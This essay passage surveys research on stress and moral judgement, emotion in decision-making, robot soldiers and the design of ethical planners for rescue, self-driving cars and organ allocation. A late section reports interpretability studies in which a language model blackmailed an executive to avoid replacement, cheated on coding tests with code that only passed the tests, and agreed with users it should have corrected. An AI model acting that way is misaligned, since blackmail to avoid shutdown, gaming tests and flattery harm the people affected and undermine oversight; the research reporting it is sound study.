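| Question | Before stress | More respect for norms | More reluctance to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the rope to save five lives? | 52% | 44% | 44% |
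| Cut the rope to spare five people a cold night? | 32% | 24% | 24% |
| Stop someone who is cutting it to spare five people a cold night? | 68% | 76% | 60% |
| Stop someone who is cutting it to save five lives? | 48% | 56% | 40% |

The first question is a traditional dilemma, where the two changes have the same effect. The last two questions distinguish them, because people who respect the norm more will intervene more often, while people who are reluctant to act will intervene less often.

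Researchers work backwards from the answers to the probabilities. In the "before stress" column, the first two questions differ only in their consequences, so C is 52% − 32% = 20%, or 0.2. The second and fourth questions differ only in what the norm requires. The gap between them is 16 points, a fifth of the 80% of answers not determined by consequences, so N is 0.2. Half of the remaining 64% are "yes", so I is 0.5.

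Li, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Deconfounding the effects of acute stress on abstract moral dilemma judgment*, applied the model to 78 students' judgements of 24 dilemmas. Students under acute stress were more sensitive to norms and more reluctant to act. Earlier experimenters may therefore have counted some general reluctance to act as deontological judgement.

The model assumes that people consider consequences first, then norms, and only then fall back on a preference for action or inaction, but nobody has shown that they do. It also assumes that participants agree with the researchers about which norm applies and whether the benefits exceed the costs. Some estimates suggest that they often disagree. In *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2018) estimated C at 0.131, N at 0.145 and I at 0.451 in a group of Chinese students. With these values,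 the students would approve of an action about 41% of the time even when a norm forbids it and it does more harm than good. It is hard to believe that so many of them understood those stories as the researchers intended.

### Long-term stress and contrary results

Zhang and colleagues studied chronic stress, which lasts for weeks or longer. They asked 197 students how often in the past month they had felt, for example, unable to cope, and compared their stress scores with their answers to dilemmas. More stressed students gave slightly fewer utilitarian answers (*r* = −0.16), but stress explained only about 2% of the variation between students. When the researchers split the students into two halves by stress level, only reluctance to act differed, with I at 0.47 in the high-stress half and 0.41 in the low-stress half. If C and N are the same for both halves, this difference lowers approval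 in the traditional dilemmas from about 57% to about 52%.

Even this small effect may not be real. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025) reanalysed the original data in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*. The students had rated each action on a scale from 1 to 6, and Zhang and colleagues had reduced these ratings to yes or no. With the full ratings and the full range of stress scores, the link between stress and inaction was no longer statistically significant. Zou and colleagues then ran a new study with 208 people, analysed the answers in four ways, and found no link in any of the analyses.

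The new study cannot rule out a small effect, since the researchers calculated that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting correlations as weak as the ones they observed. Its participants also reported much less stress than those in the original study, averaging 12 out of 40 compared with 26.5. If chronic stress changes moral judgement only when it is severe, a study of fairly relaxed people would probably miss the effect.

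Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, surveyed 337 American students during the pandemic and found nearly the opposite of what the dual-process model predicts. More stressed students were less sensitive to norms (*r* = −0.19), slightly more sensitive to consequences (*r* = 0.12), and no more reluctant to act. In a separate test, they were also slightly more likely to reason from personal interest, which partly accounted for their lower sensitivity to norms.

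Chen and colleagues cite two other pandemic studies. In one, people who were more tired of information about COVID-19 gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas about the disease. In the other, frontline health workers reported more stress and leaned more towards utilitarian answers, though the researchers did not directly test whether the two were related. Possibly, long exhaustion dulls emotions, whereas a sudden scare sharpens them. The pandemic dilemmas were also impersonal, so they may not have provoked a strong emotional reaction. But these are surveys, and people who are stressed for months may differ from others in many ways. Students who distrust institutions, for instance, might be both more anxious and inclined to give rules less weight.

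### Are the changed answers worse?

The acute-stress experiments do not show that stress damages moral judgement, because researchers cannot call an answer to the footbridge case a mistake without first taking a side in ethics. Stress made people's answers worse if it is right to push the man, but better if it is wrong. For some other decisions, there is evidence that stress does damage judgement. Starcke and colleagues cite studies of gambling games in which stressed players make choices that lose them money in the long run. Researchers can count these choices as mistakes because they can work out which choices pay best.

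The answers of calm people are not much help as a standard, because calm people disagree with each other. In the study by Starcke and colleagues, the unstressed students gave utilitarian answers almost exactly half the time. Their average cannot serve as the correct answer, because 50% is not an answer to any of the moral questions they were asked.

Greene has a better argument for distrusting emotional responses to dilemmas. He compares them to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well in the situations they were made for and badly in unusual ones. If stress makes people rely on emotional responses in a situation that neither evolution nor experience has prepared them for, their judgements should get worse. The philosopher Selim Berker replied in 2009 that this argument relies on a moral assumption. We can say that emotional responses react to the wrong things, such as whether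 the agent uses his muscles, only if we have already decided that those things do not matter morally, and we cannot decide that from brain scans or response times.

Stress also changes some choices in ways that most people would welcome. Li and colleagues mention experiments on everyday moral decisions in which stressed participants chose the altruistic option more often than unstressed ones. These results don't show that stress improves moral judgement in general, just as a drop in utilitarian answers doesn't show that stress impairs it.

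### Mistakes that do not depend on a moral theory

Some mistakes are mistakes whatever one's moral views, and the simplest is getting the facts wrong. If the coordinator misreads South's chance of success as 30% instead of 40%, her estimate of the expected number of lives saved there falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and North looks better even to someone who cares only about how many lives are saved. A utilitarian and a defender of promises can agree that she made an error, even if the defender of promises is glad about the result.

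Simulated emergencies provide some evidence of such errors. Vicki LeBlanc and colleagues reported in 2005 that paramedics calculated drug doses less accurately after a stressful simulated case. In 2012 they reported that paramedics who had treated a simulated patient under high stress recorded more details that were not part of the case. These results are more troubling than a drop in utilitarian answers, because a drug dose can be plainly wrong. A machine could help prevent these errors by doing the calculation or keeping the record.

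A stressed person may also overlook an option. The coordinator might spend an hour agonising over North and South while a fishing boat that could reach one of them sits in the harbour. Ordinary sacrificial dilemmas cannot reveal this mistake, because participants are given every option and may not look for others. Giora Keinan tested for it in 1987 with 101 students who solved multiple-choice problems on a computer, some of them under the threat of electric shocks. Although there was no time limit, the threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the alternatives, and their search was less orderly. These were puzzles with correct solutions, and students who searched badly tended to get more of them wrong.

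Neglecting an option is an error only if a better one was available and there was time to find it, though. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about decisions they had made at real fires. The commanders usually had not compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of something to do, imagined how it would go, and did it unless they foresaw a problem. This resembles Simon's satisficing, and it may be the best procedure available when a roof is about to collapse, although the interviews do not prove that the commanders chose well.

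A third sign of error is that the person later disowns the choice. Suppose the coordinator sends the boat North in a panic and, the next day, says that she had never thought the promise was worth that much. This is evidence against her choice by her own standards. It is weaker evidence if she has since learned that the boat came back empty, because she may only be reacting to bad luck. Wu, van Dijk and Li (2020), in *Acute stress amplifies experienced and anticipated regret in counterfactual decision-making*, found that stressed people feel more regret about their choices and expect to feel more. Regret straight after the event may therefore be another effect of the stress, so it would be better to ask her after she has calmed down.

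Real moral decisions under pressure are much harder to study than drug doses or puzzles. Hua (2025) reviewed research on stress in medicine, policing and the military, and writes that little is known about how stress affects moral judgement in professional settings. One obstacle is that dilemmas are themselves stressful, as earlier research on health workers found. Doctors who felt more stressed may have been facing harder cases, so the difficulty of the case, rather than the stress, could explain a bad decision.

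Researchers could get around this by giving rescue coordinators the same simulated emergency and randomly assigning some of them to a stressful version. They could then check which facts each coordinator remembered and whether she noticed the fishing boat. A week later, before telling her how the rescue turned out, they could ask whether she stood by her choice. A coordinator who had the facts right, had looked for other boats and still preferred to keep her promise would not have made any of these three mistakes, even if she had been stressed.

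## Whether a decision-maker without emotions chooses better

A search planner cannot panic, so fear will never make it misread South's odds. Emotions can get in the way of moral choices, but they may also alert people to things that matter. A decision-maker without emotions may therefore not make better moral choices, although many people expect it to. The most detailed argument for the unemotional machine comes from research on war.

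### Arkin's argument for robot soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, predicted in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots would eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He meant robots that can select and attack a target without further human help once someone has given them a task.

Arkin's main evidence about humans was a US Army survey. Army experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006, as Harben reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007). The figures below are those Arkin cited, except for the exact numbers on torture, which come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

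| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done this as those with low levels.

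Arkin thought robots could do better than human soldiers, partly because engineers can leave out anger and fear. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified its target, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress distort or ignore information that conflicts with what they expect. Arkin believed this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and they could report violations by the human soldiers beside them. They would not have to be perfect, because fewer civilians would die if robots broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

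### How much of the problem is emotion?

The survey mostly measured attitudes, and people do not always act on their attitudes. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official replied that the troops were "not acting on those thoughts" and credited their leaders and training. This is a fair point about the torture figures, but it does not apply to the 10% who said they had mistreated someone or damaged property.

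Anger also seems to explain only part of the mistreatment. If, for example, half of the troops were very angry and were twice as likely as the rest to mistreat noncombatants, an overall rate of 10% would mean about 13.3% of the angry half and 6.7% of the others did so. Even if anger caused that whole difference, eliminating it would only lower the overall rate to 6.7%, two thirds of the original. Anger may also have caused less than that, because heavy combat and the loss of a comrade were also associated with more violations, and both could make people angry.

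Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes poor training, pressure to produce a high body count, and unclear orders, which a robot could also receive. He notes that armies sometimes kill civilians because it helps them win, but he considers this way of thinking alien to artificial intelligence. That seems too optimistic, since a planner told only to maximise the chance of victory would kill civilians whenever that helped.

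The military's own remedy was better training in battlefield ethics, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) covers strategies for improving it. Arkin doubted that training could be enough because he thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the laws of war amid the horrors of combat.

Arkin is probably right that a robot could risk holding its fire, but this is because it is expendable. A remote-controlled vehicle with a human operator has the same advantage. Arkin worries about such operators, citing the view that people find it easier to kill from a distance because they can avoid thinking of their victims as human beings. If so, some emotions restrain soldiers, and a machine without emotions would lack that restraint as well as anger.

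Arkin also cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in an engagement, though 80% had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned Marshall's evidence. But if many soldiers are that reluctant to kill, their reluctance protects civilians as well as enemies, and a robot's designers would have to replace it.

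### Recognising when a rule applies

The laws of war forbid attacks on people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), such as those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. A programmer can build this rule into a robot, but the software must still judge whether it applies to a particular person. A man lying next to a rifle may be dying, surrendering or waiting to shoot. If the software wrongly classifies him as a fighter, a robot that reliably follows the rule could still attack him.

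Eurasia Review's *Lethal Autonomous Systems And The Future Of Warfare* lists two deadly mistakes involving automated air defence: the Iranian airliner, and a British Tornado jet that American forces shot down in 2003. The computers on the *Vincennes* had recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, so this accident supports Arkin's point about people under stress. A Patriot missile system has no emotions, but it still misidentified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and its crew trusted it.

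Recognising a surrender depends on understanding what someone intends. Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), agrees that machines need not have the fears and prejudices that lead people astray, and that they might consider more options than a person could. But he argues that they would have to read facial expressions and take into account that people have their own beliefs and intentions. He leaves open whether they would need simulated emotions to do this well.

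Arkin accepts much of this. In his later essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he describes recognising who is *hors de combat* as one of several profound technical challenges, and he expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met international standards.

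### Emotion as information

Arkin treats emotion mostly as interference, but the neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks people need it to decide well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could work out the likely consequences of an action. But he could not keep a job, lost his savings in a foolish business venture, and described all of this with almost no emotion.

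Damasio's explanation is the somatic-marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain stores a link between that kind of choice and the bodily state that came with the result, such as sweating or a tight stomach. When the person later considers a similar option, the brain brings back some of that state, or a copy of it, and the unpleasant feeling marks the option as bad. The person can then discard it quickly and think carefully about the few left. Damasio believed that these links depend on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, low and near the midline. Someone with damage there could still list the pros and cons but would get no signal about which to take seriously.

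Damasio and colleagues tested this idea with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw from four decks without knowing what is in them. Two decks pay $100 for every card and the other two pay $50, but some cards also carry penalties:

| | Winnings from 10 cards | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each $100 deck | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Each $50 deck | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

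Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept returning to the $100 ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy players, unlike the patients, also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

Critics have found other explanations for both results. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better, so they might have been acting on this knowledge rather than on a bodily signal. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with large wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When the penalties came earlier, patients did about as well as healthy people, so their trouble may have been in unlearning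 a first impression. The card game is therefore weak evidence for Damasio's particular mechanism. But Elliot's case still counts against the view that intelligence and knowledge of the consequences are enough for good decisions.

### Moral judgement after brain damage

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. Everyone judged 18 stories that raised no moral question, 11 impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 personal ones. The six patients gave much the same answers as everyone else to most of these. But they were more likely to approve of the proposed act in personal dilemmas that divide healthy people, such as smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding.

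Six patients is a small sample, but other researchers have found the same pattern, and measurements of sweating suggest an explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which healthy people with stronger skin responses to a dilemma were less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. Patients with ventromedial damage endorsed the harm without first showing this response. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, who had stronger skin responses than normal and gave fewer utilitarian answers.

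*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of patients with such damage, reports that ventromedial patients decide faster than healthy people. There is therefore no sign that they are thinking harder, which is a reason to doubt that the damage removes a bias and leaves pure reasoning behind. The review also reports that they tend to judge other people by results and neglect intentions. Suppose a man tries to sink the rescue boat but drills into the wrong boat. Most people would judge him harshly, but someone who looks only at the outcome might see little wrong. Even a strict utilitarian has reason to care what he intended, because he may try again.

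These patients are not always calm, either. In another 2007 experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which looks more like anger than calculation. Researchers also disagree about what the damaged region does. In *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, Hu and Jiang (2014) describe its exact function as still underspecified and discuss a theory that it integrates different considerations into an overall judgement. If that theory is right, the damage may take away more than emotion.

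Some groups without brain lesions show a similar pattern. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012), 20 alcohol-dependent patients gave more utilitarian answers to 50 stories than 20 healthy people did, though few would expect alcohol dependence to improve moral reasoning.

### Psychopathic traits and concern for others

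In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro gave 208 students 14 sacrificial dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, were also more willing, as were those who saw less meaning in life. These were ordinary students, not clinical psychopaths, and a correlation cannot show whether the sacrifice is right. But it suggests that some people approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save others because the act does not bother them much.

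If utilitarian answers came from a wish to help everyone equally, the people who give them should be unusually generous to strangers. Guy Kahane and colleagues tested this in four studies published in 2015. In one, people who gave more utilitarian answers donated less of their money to charity, identified less with humanity as a whole and agreed more strongly that it is rational to look after oneself. In two others, utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas were not associated with utilitarian views about making sacrifices oneself or helping distant people in need. This remained true after the researchers controlled for antisocial traits.

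The psychologist Paul Conway argues in *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?* that someone may give utilitarian answers because they care a lot about saving five people or because they care little about killing one. Researchers can distinguish these motives with methods like the CNI model. People with psychopathic traits are less concerned about harm, but they are also somewhat less concerned about achieving the best outcome. People who care deeply about being moral tend to score highly on both concerns, which is presumably why they find the dilemmas difficult.

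Kahane, commenting on Conway's essay, questions whether the effort that some people put into utilitarian answers shows better reasoning. Nobody has to think hard to see that five is more than one, so the effort may go into suppressing a strong reaction, which can be a mistake. Walking away from a train crash might take just as much effort, because the person would have to suppress the urge to help.

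Together, these studies suggest that people with less emotion notice or care about different things, not that they reason more clearly about the same things. Suppose a rescue coordinator feels nothing about her promise to North. She may correctly calculate that South is ahead by 0.2 expected lives, but this doesn't show that the promise is unimportant. She may have failed to consider it. A planner is in the same position unless somebody gives the promise a weight or writes a constraint about it. Machines might not need emotions for this, but they need some way to give weight to the right facts.

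### Do machines have anything like stress?

A planner with a written objective function has nothing like stress. A deadline may make it return a poor plan, but does not change the value it assigns to lives or promises. A system that learns its values from records of human decisions could reproduce the effects of stress if many of the people who made those decisions were frightened at the time. Language models are the hardest case, because they learn from huge amounts of text by and about people under pressure.

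In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80. The model averaged about 31 normally, about 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events such as accidents and combat, and about 44 when relaxation exercises followed the accounts. This "state anxiety" is a change in how the model answers a questionnaire, and a system trained to continue text plausibly could well give anxious answers after a frightening story. The experiment did not test whether the model's decisions also changed.

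Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). They had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. To get a pattern, or vector, for each emotion, they recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed the stories, averaged them for that emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The patterns seem to reflect meaning and not just particular words. When the researchers changed only the number in a message about a painkiller dose, the patterns changed with how dangerous the dose was.

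They could then add a pattern to the model's activity, or subtract it, and see what happened. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex's emails reveal that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle:

| Change to the model's activity | Rate of blackmail |
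|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

These changes were small, about 5% of the usual size of the model's activity. The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot would use blackmail in real use, but they do show that the patterns help to cause the behaviour.

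Pressure can also activate the "desperate" pattern without any intervention. In a similar scenario, the pattern was strong while the model reasoned about a deadline seven minutes away. It also appeared in an ordinary programming session when the model noted how much of its text allowance it had used. The blackmail scenario comes from an earlier study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who found that models from every developer they tested sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. The study shows that threats can affect what models do, but not that anything like desperation was responsible.

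None of this means that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" for patterns that influence behaviour much as an emotion would influence a person's, and they make no claim about experience. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this with computer memory. When a laptop stores and retrieves a photograph, we call this memory without supposing that the laptop experiences anything. The patterns also differ from human moods. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while, but the patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next bit of text, including other characters' emotions.

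Reducing a negative emotion did not always improve the model's behavior. Subtracting "nervous" led to more blackmail, and the model's written reasoning became more confident and showed fewer moral reservations. This loosely resembles the findings on psychopathic traits, although those are correlations in people rather than results of an intervention on software. Adding "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users when it should have corrected them.

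A model's tone is also an unreliable guide to these states. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not honestly complete and measured how often it cheated, such as by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they moved from subtracting "desperate" to adding it. In one task, the model with added desperation cheated every time, compared with 30% of the time normally, yet its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion.

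## How a machine computes the best plan, and where computation runs out

A planner with a written objective function has the best claim to instrumental rationality, because once its designers have decided what counts as a good result, it can choose a plan by calculation alone.

### From actions to a plan

To build a planner, engineers list the situations that could arise, called states, and the actions available in each. The planner predicts the possible results of each action, usually with a probability for each result. It then scores the results with the objective function and searches for the plan with the best score.

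If the boat can make only one trip, the search is trivial, because there are just two plans. Suppose instead that there is enough daylight for the boat to try each group once, but that whoever waits for the second trip will be harder to save. North's chance would fall from 90% to 50%, because the water there is colder, and South's from 40% to 35%. South still looks better for the first trip, but going North first gives a better total:

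- **South, then North:** 2.0 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0 expected lives
- **North, then South:** 1.8 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.55 expected lives

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a general method for problems like this in the 1950s. It relies on an equation for the value of a state, which is the best total score that the planner can expect from that point on:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

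- **s** is the current state, such as "both groups waiting, two trips left", and **V(s)** is its value.
- **a** is an action, and **maxₐ** means choosing the action that makes the bracket as large as possible.
- **R(s, a)** is the immediate reward the planner expects from the action, here the expected number of people saved on this trip.
- **P(s′ | s, a)** is the probability that the action leads to the next state, s′. The symbol **Σ** means adding up over all possible next states.
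- **γ** is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that fixes how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The planner works backwards from the last trip. With one trip left, the state in which only South is waiting has a value of 1.75, and the one in which only North is waiting has a value of 1.0. The planner adds these values to the rewards for the first trip to get the totals above. These totals use γ = 1, so a life saved on the second trip counts as much as one saved on the first. If a designer set γ below about 0.27, the planner would send the boat South first.

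The equation accounts only for what comes next, so an earlier promise counts only if the state or the reward includes it. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that people judging an action also consider the past, for example whether the action would betray someone who has been loyal.

Conitzer and colleagues give another example of what a standard description can miss. A runaway train will kill one person unless someone diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. A game tree, the usual diagram of choices and outcomes, has two identical branches here, so it cannot distinguish killing someone from letting someone die. They suggest labelling one option at each decision as the passive one. Programmers can often repair a description this way, but only for considerations they have thought of.

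### Three ways to include the promise

The planner can include the coordinator's promise in a weighted sum. If keeping the promise is worth *w* lives, North scores 1.8 + *w* and South scores 2.0, so the planner picks North whenever *w* is more than 0.2.

She could instead add a constraint excluding any plan that breaks a promise. That would leave only North, even if there were 500 people in South. If she had promised both groups a boat, no plan would satisfy the constraint.

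The remaining method is a strict order of priorities. The planner compares plans on the top priority and uses the next one only to break ties. If saving lives comes first, the planner will choose a plan expected to save even 0.001 more lives than the alternatives, whatever promises it breaks.

| Objective | North | South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number saved | 1.8 | 2.0 | South |
| Chance that anyone is saved | 0.9 | 0.4 | North |
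| Expected number saved, plus 0.5 for keeping the promise | 2.3 | 2.0 | North |
| Expected number saved, but never break a promise | 1.8 | Excluded | North |
| Expected number saved first, promise second | 1.8 | 2.0 | South |
| Promise first, expected number saved second | Kept | Broken | North |

South's lead in expected lives also depends on a forecast. With a 36% chance of rescue, South's five people give 1.8 expected lives, the same as North, so North leads if the chance is any lower. Suppose the 40% estimate came from 50 similar rescues, of which 20 succeeded. Its standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be below 36%. A planner that counts only expected lives should still choose South if 40% is its best estimate, but that choice is much less secure than the figures of 2.0 and 1.8 suggest.

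Someone might object that both plans are unfair because each leaves one group with no chance. A planner could instead maximize the lowest individual chance of survival by drawing lots, sending the boat North with a probability of about 31% and South with a probability of about 69%. Each of the seven people would then have about a 28% chance of survival. The expected number saved would be 1.94, which is 0.06 lower than if the boat always went South.

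The same methods appear in proposals for allocating donated organs. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, the medical ethicist Robert Veatch proposed a strict order in which principles such as equal treatment rank above achieving the most benefit. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, maximises the expected benefit of liver transplants under constraints. The model may use a predicted difference between patients only if confidence in the prediction is high enough, and it may not pass over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. Someone has to decide how small a gain is marginal, so using constraints does not always avoid the problem of setting weights.

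### An ethical planner for cars

Self-driving cars redistribute risk all the time, not just in crashes. A car that leaves more room for a lorry on its left may pass closer to a cyclist on its right. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that takes these risks into account using all three methods.

The planner repeatedly generates many trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. Geisslinger said in Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill* that the planner chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second.

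The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on how often serious injuries occur in US crash records. It depends on factors such as the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact, and whether a person is inside a vehicle. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the formula gives the cyclist a change in velocity 15 times the car's. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

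The planner then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk goes to a lower level. The car will therefore stay behind cyclists if overtaking them is too dangerous, but it can exceed the maximum risk if it has no alternative. This prevents the risk constraint from excluding every plan.

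Within the chosen level, the planner takes the trajectory with the lowest cost. For valid trajectories, the cost combines risk, passenger comfort and progress towards the destination. If there are no valid trajectories, only risk counts. The formula for the cost of risk is

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where each *w* is a weight and each *J* measures one principle:

- **J_B, overall risk,** is the average risk to all road users.
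- **J_E, equality,** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- **J_M, priority for the worst-off,** is based on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **J_R, responsibility,** adds up the risks to people who helped to create the danger, in proportion to their responsibility. Subtracting it makes their risks count for less. Someone who breaks a traffic rule bears some responsibility, and so does every driver of a motor vehicle, because of its mass.

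The equality term can have odd results. Suppose there is one passenger and one cyclist, average risk and equality have equal weights, and everything else is the same for these three invented trajectories:

| | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Trajectory B | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
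| Trajectory C | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |

The planner prefers B, which seems reasonable because B protects the cyclist with only a small rise in average risk. But it also prefers C to A, although C is more dangerous for both people. Philosophers call this levelling down. The weighted sum alone does not exclude C, though the limit on acceptable risk might in a particular case.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, along with a "selfish" planner that considered only risks to the car and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less. The planners differed less clearly in the harm caused by simulated accidents,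 which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

These tests weighted the principles equally, but only as an example. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The results therefore show that the planner can shift risk away from cyclists, but not how well the complete formula works or whether the weights are right.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner for taking some ethical principles out of context and using principles that can conflict, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes another vehicle through the driver's blind spot and then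 moves in front. The self-driving car may have tracked the other vehicle perfectly, while the other driver did not know it was coming.

Their own planner therefore estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do. It can minimise the risk from the car's point of view, from everyone else's, or the average of the two, which they call collective risk. In one simulated merge, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less certain.

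Across 683 simulated scenarios, minimising collective risk instead of the car's own risk cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only other people's risks had the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger. A planner that minimises collective risk should score well on that measure, so the small increase in the car's risk is more informative. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not respond to the car, so it is unclear how the planner would perform in real traffic.

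### Leaving the choice among good policies to people

A planner can calculate the Pareto-optimal plans, which cannot be improved on one value without loss on another, and leave people to choose among them. Suppose the boat could also reach South by a longer route with a 35% chance of success. That route would give 1.75 expected lives saved and a 35% chance of saving anyone, so the direct route is better on both values. The planner can reject the longer route however the two values are weighted. It cannot reject North or the direct route to South this way, because each is better than the other on one value.

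In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues used this approach to compare policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. The sickest patient may be far from the donor, and a long journey can damage the liver. The researchers simulated seven kinds of policy using records of patients and organs from 2010 and 2011, and averaged the results of 20 runs for each policy.

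One kind ranks most patients by their medical urgency score minus λ times their distance from the donor hospital. As with the exam timetables, whoever sets the weight, λ, decides the result. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 600 miles away, while another has a score of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.005, their totals are 32 and 29.5, so the sicker patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.02, the totals are 23 and 28, so the nearer patient gets it.

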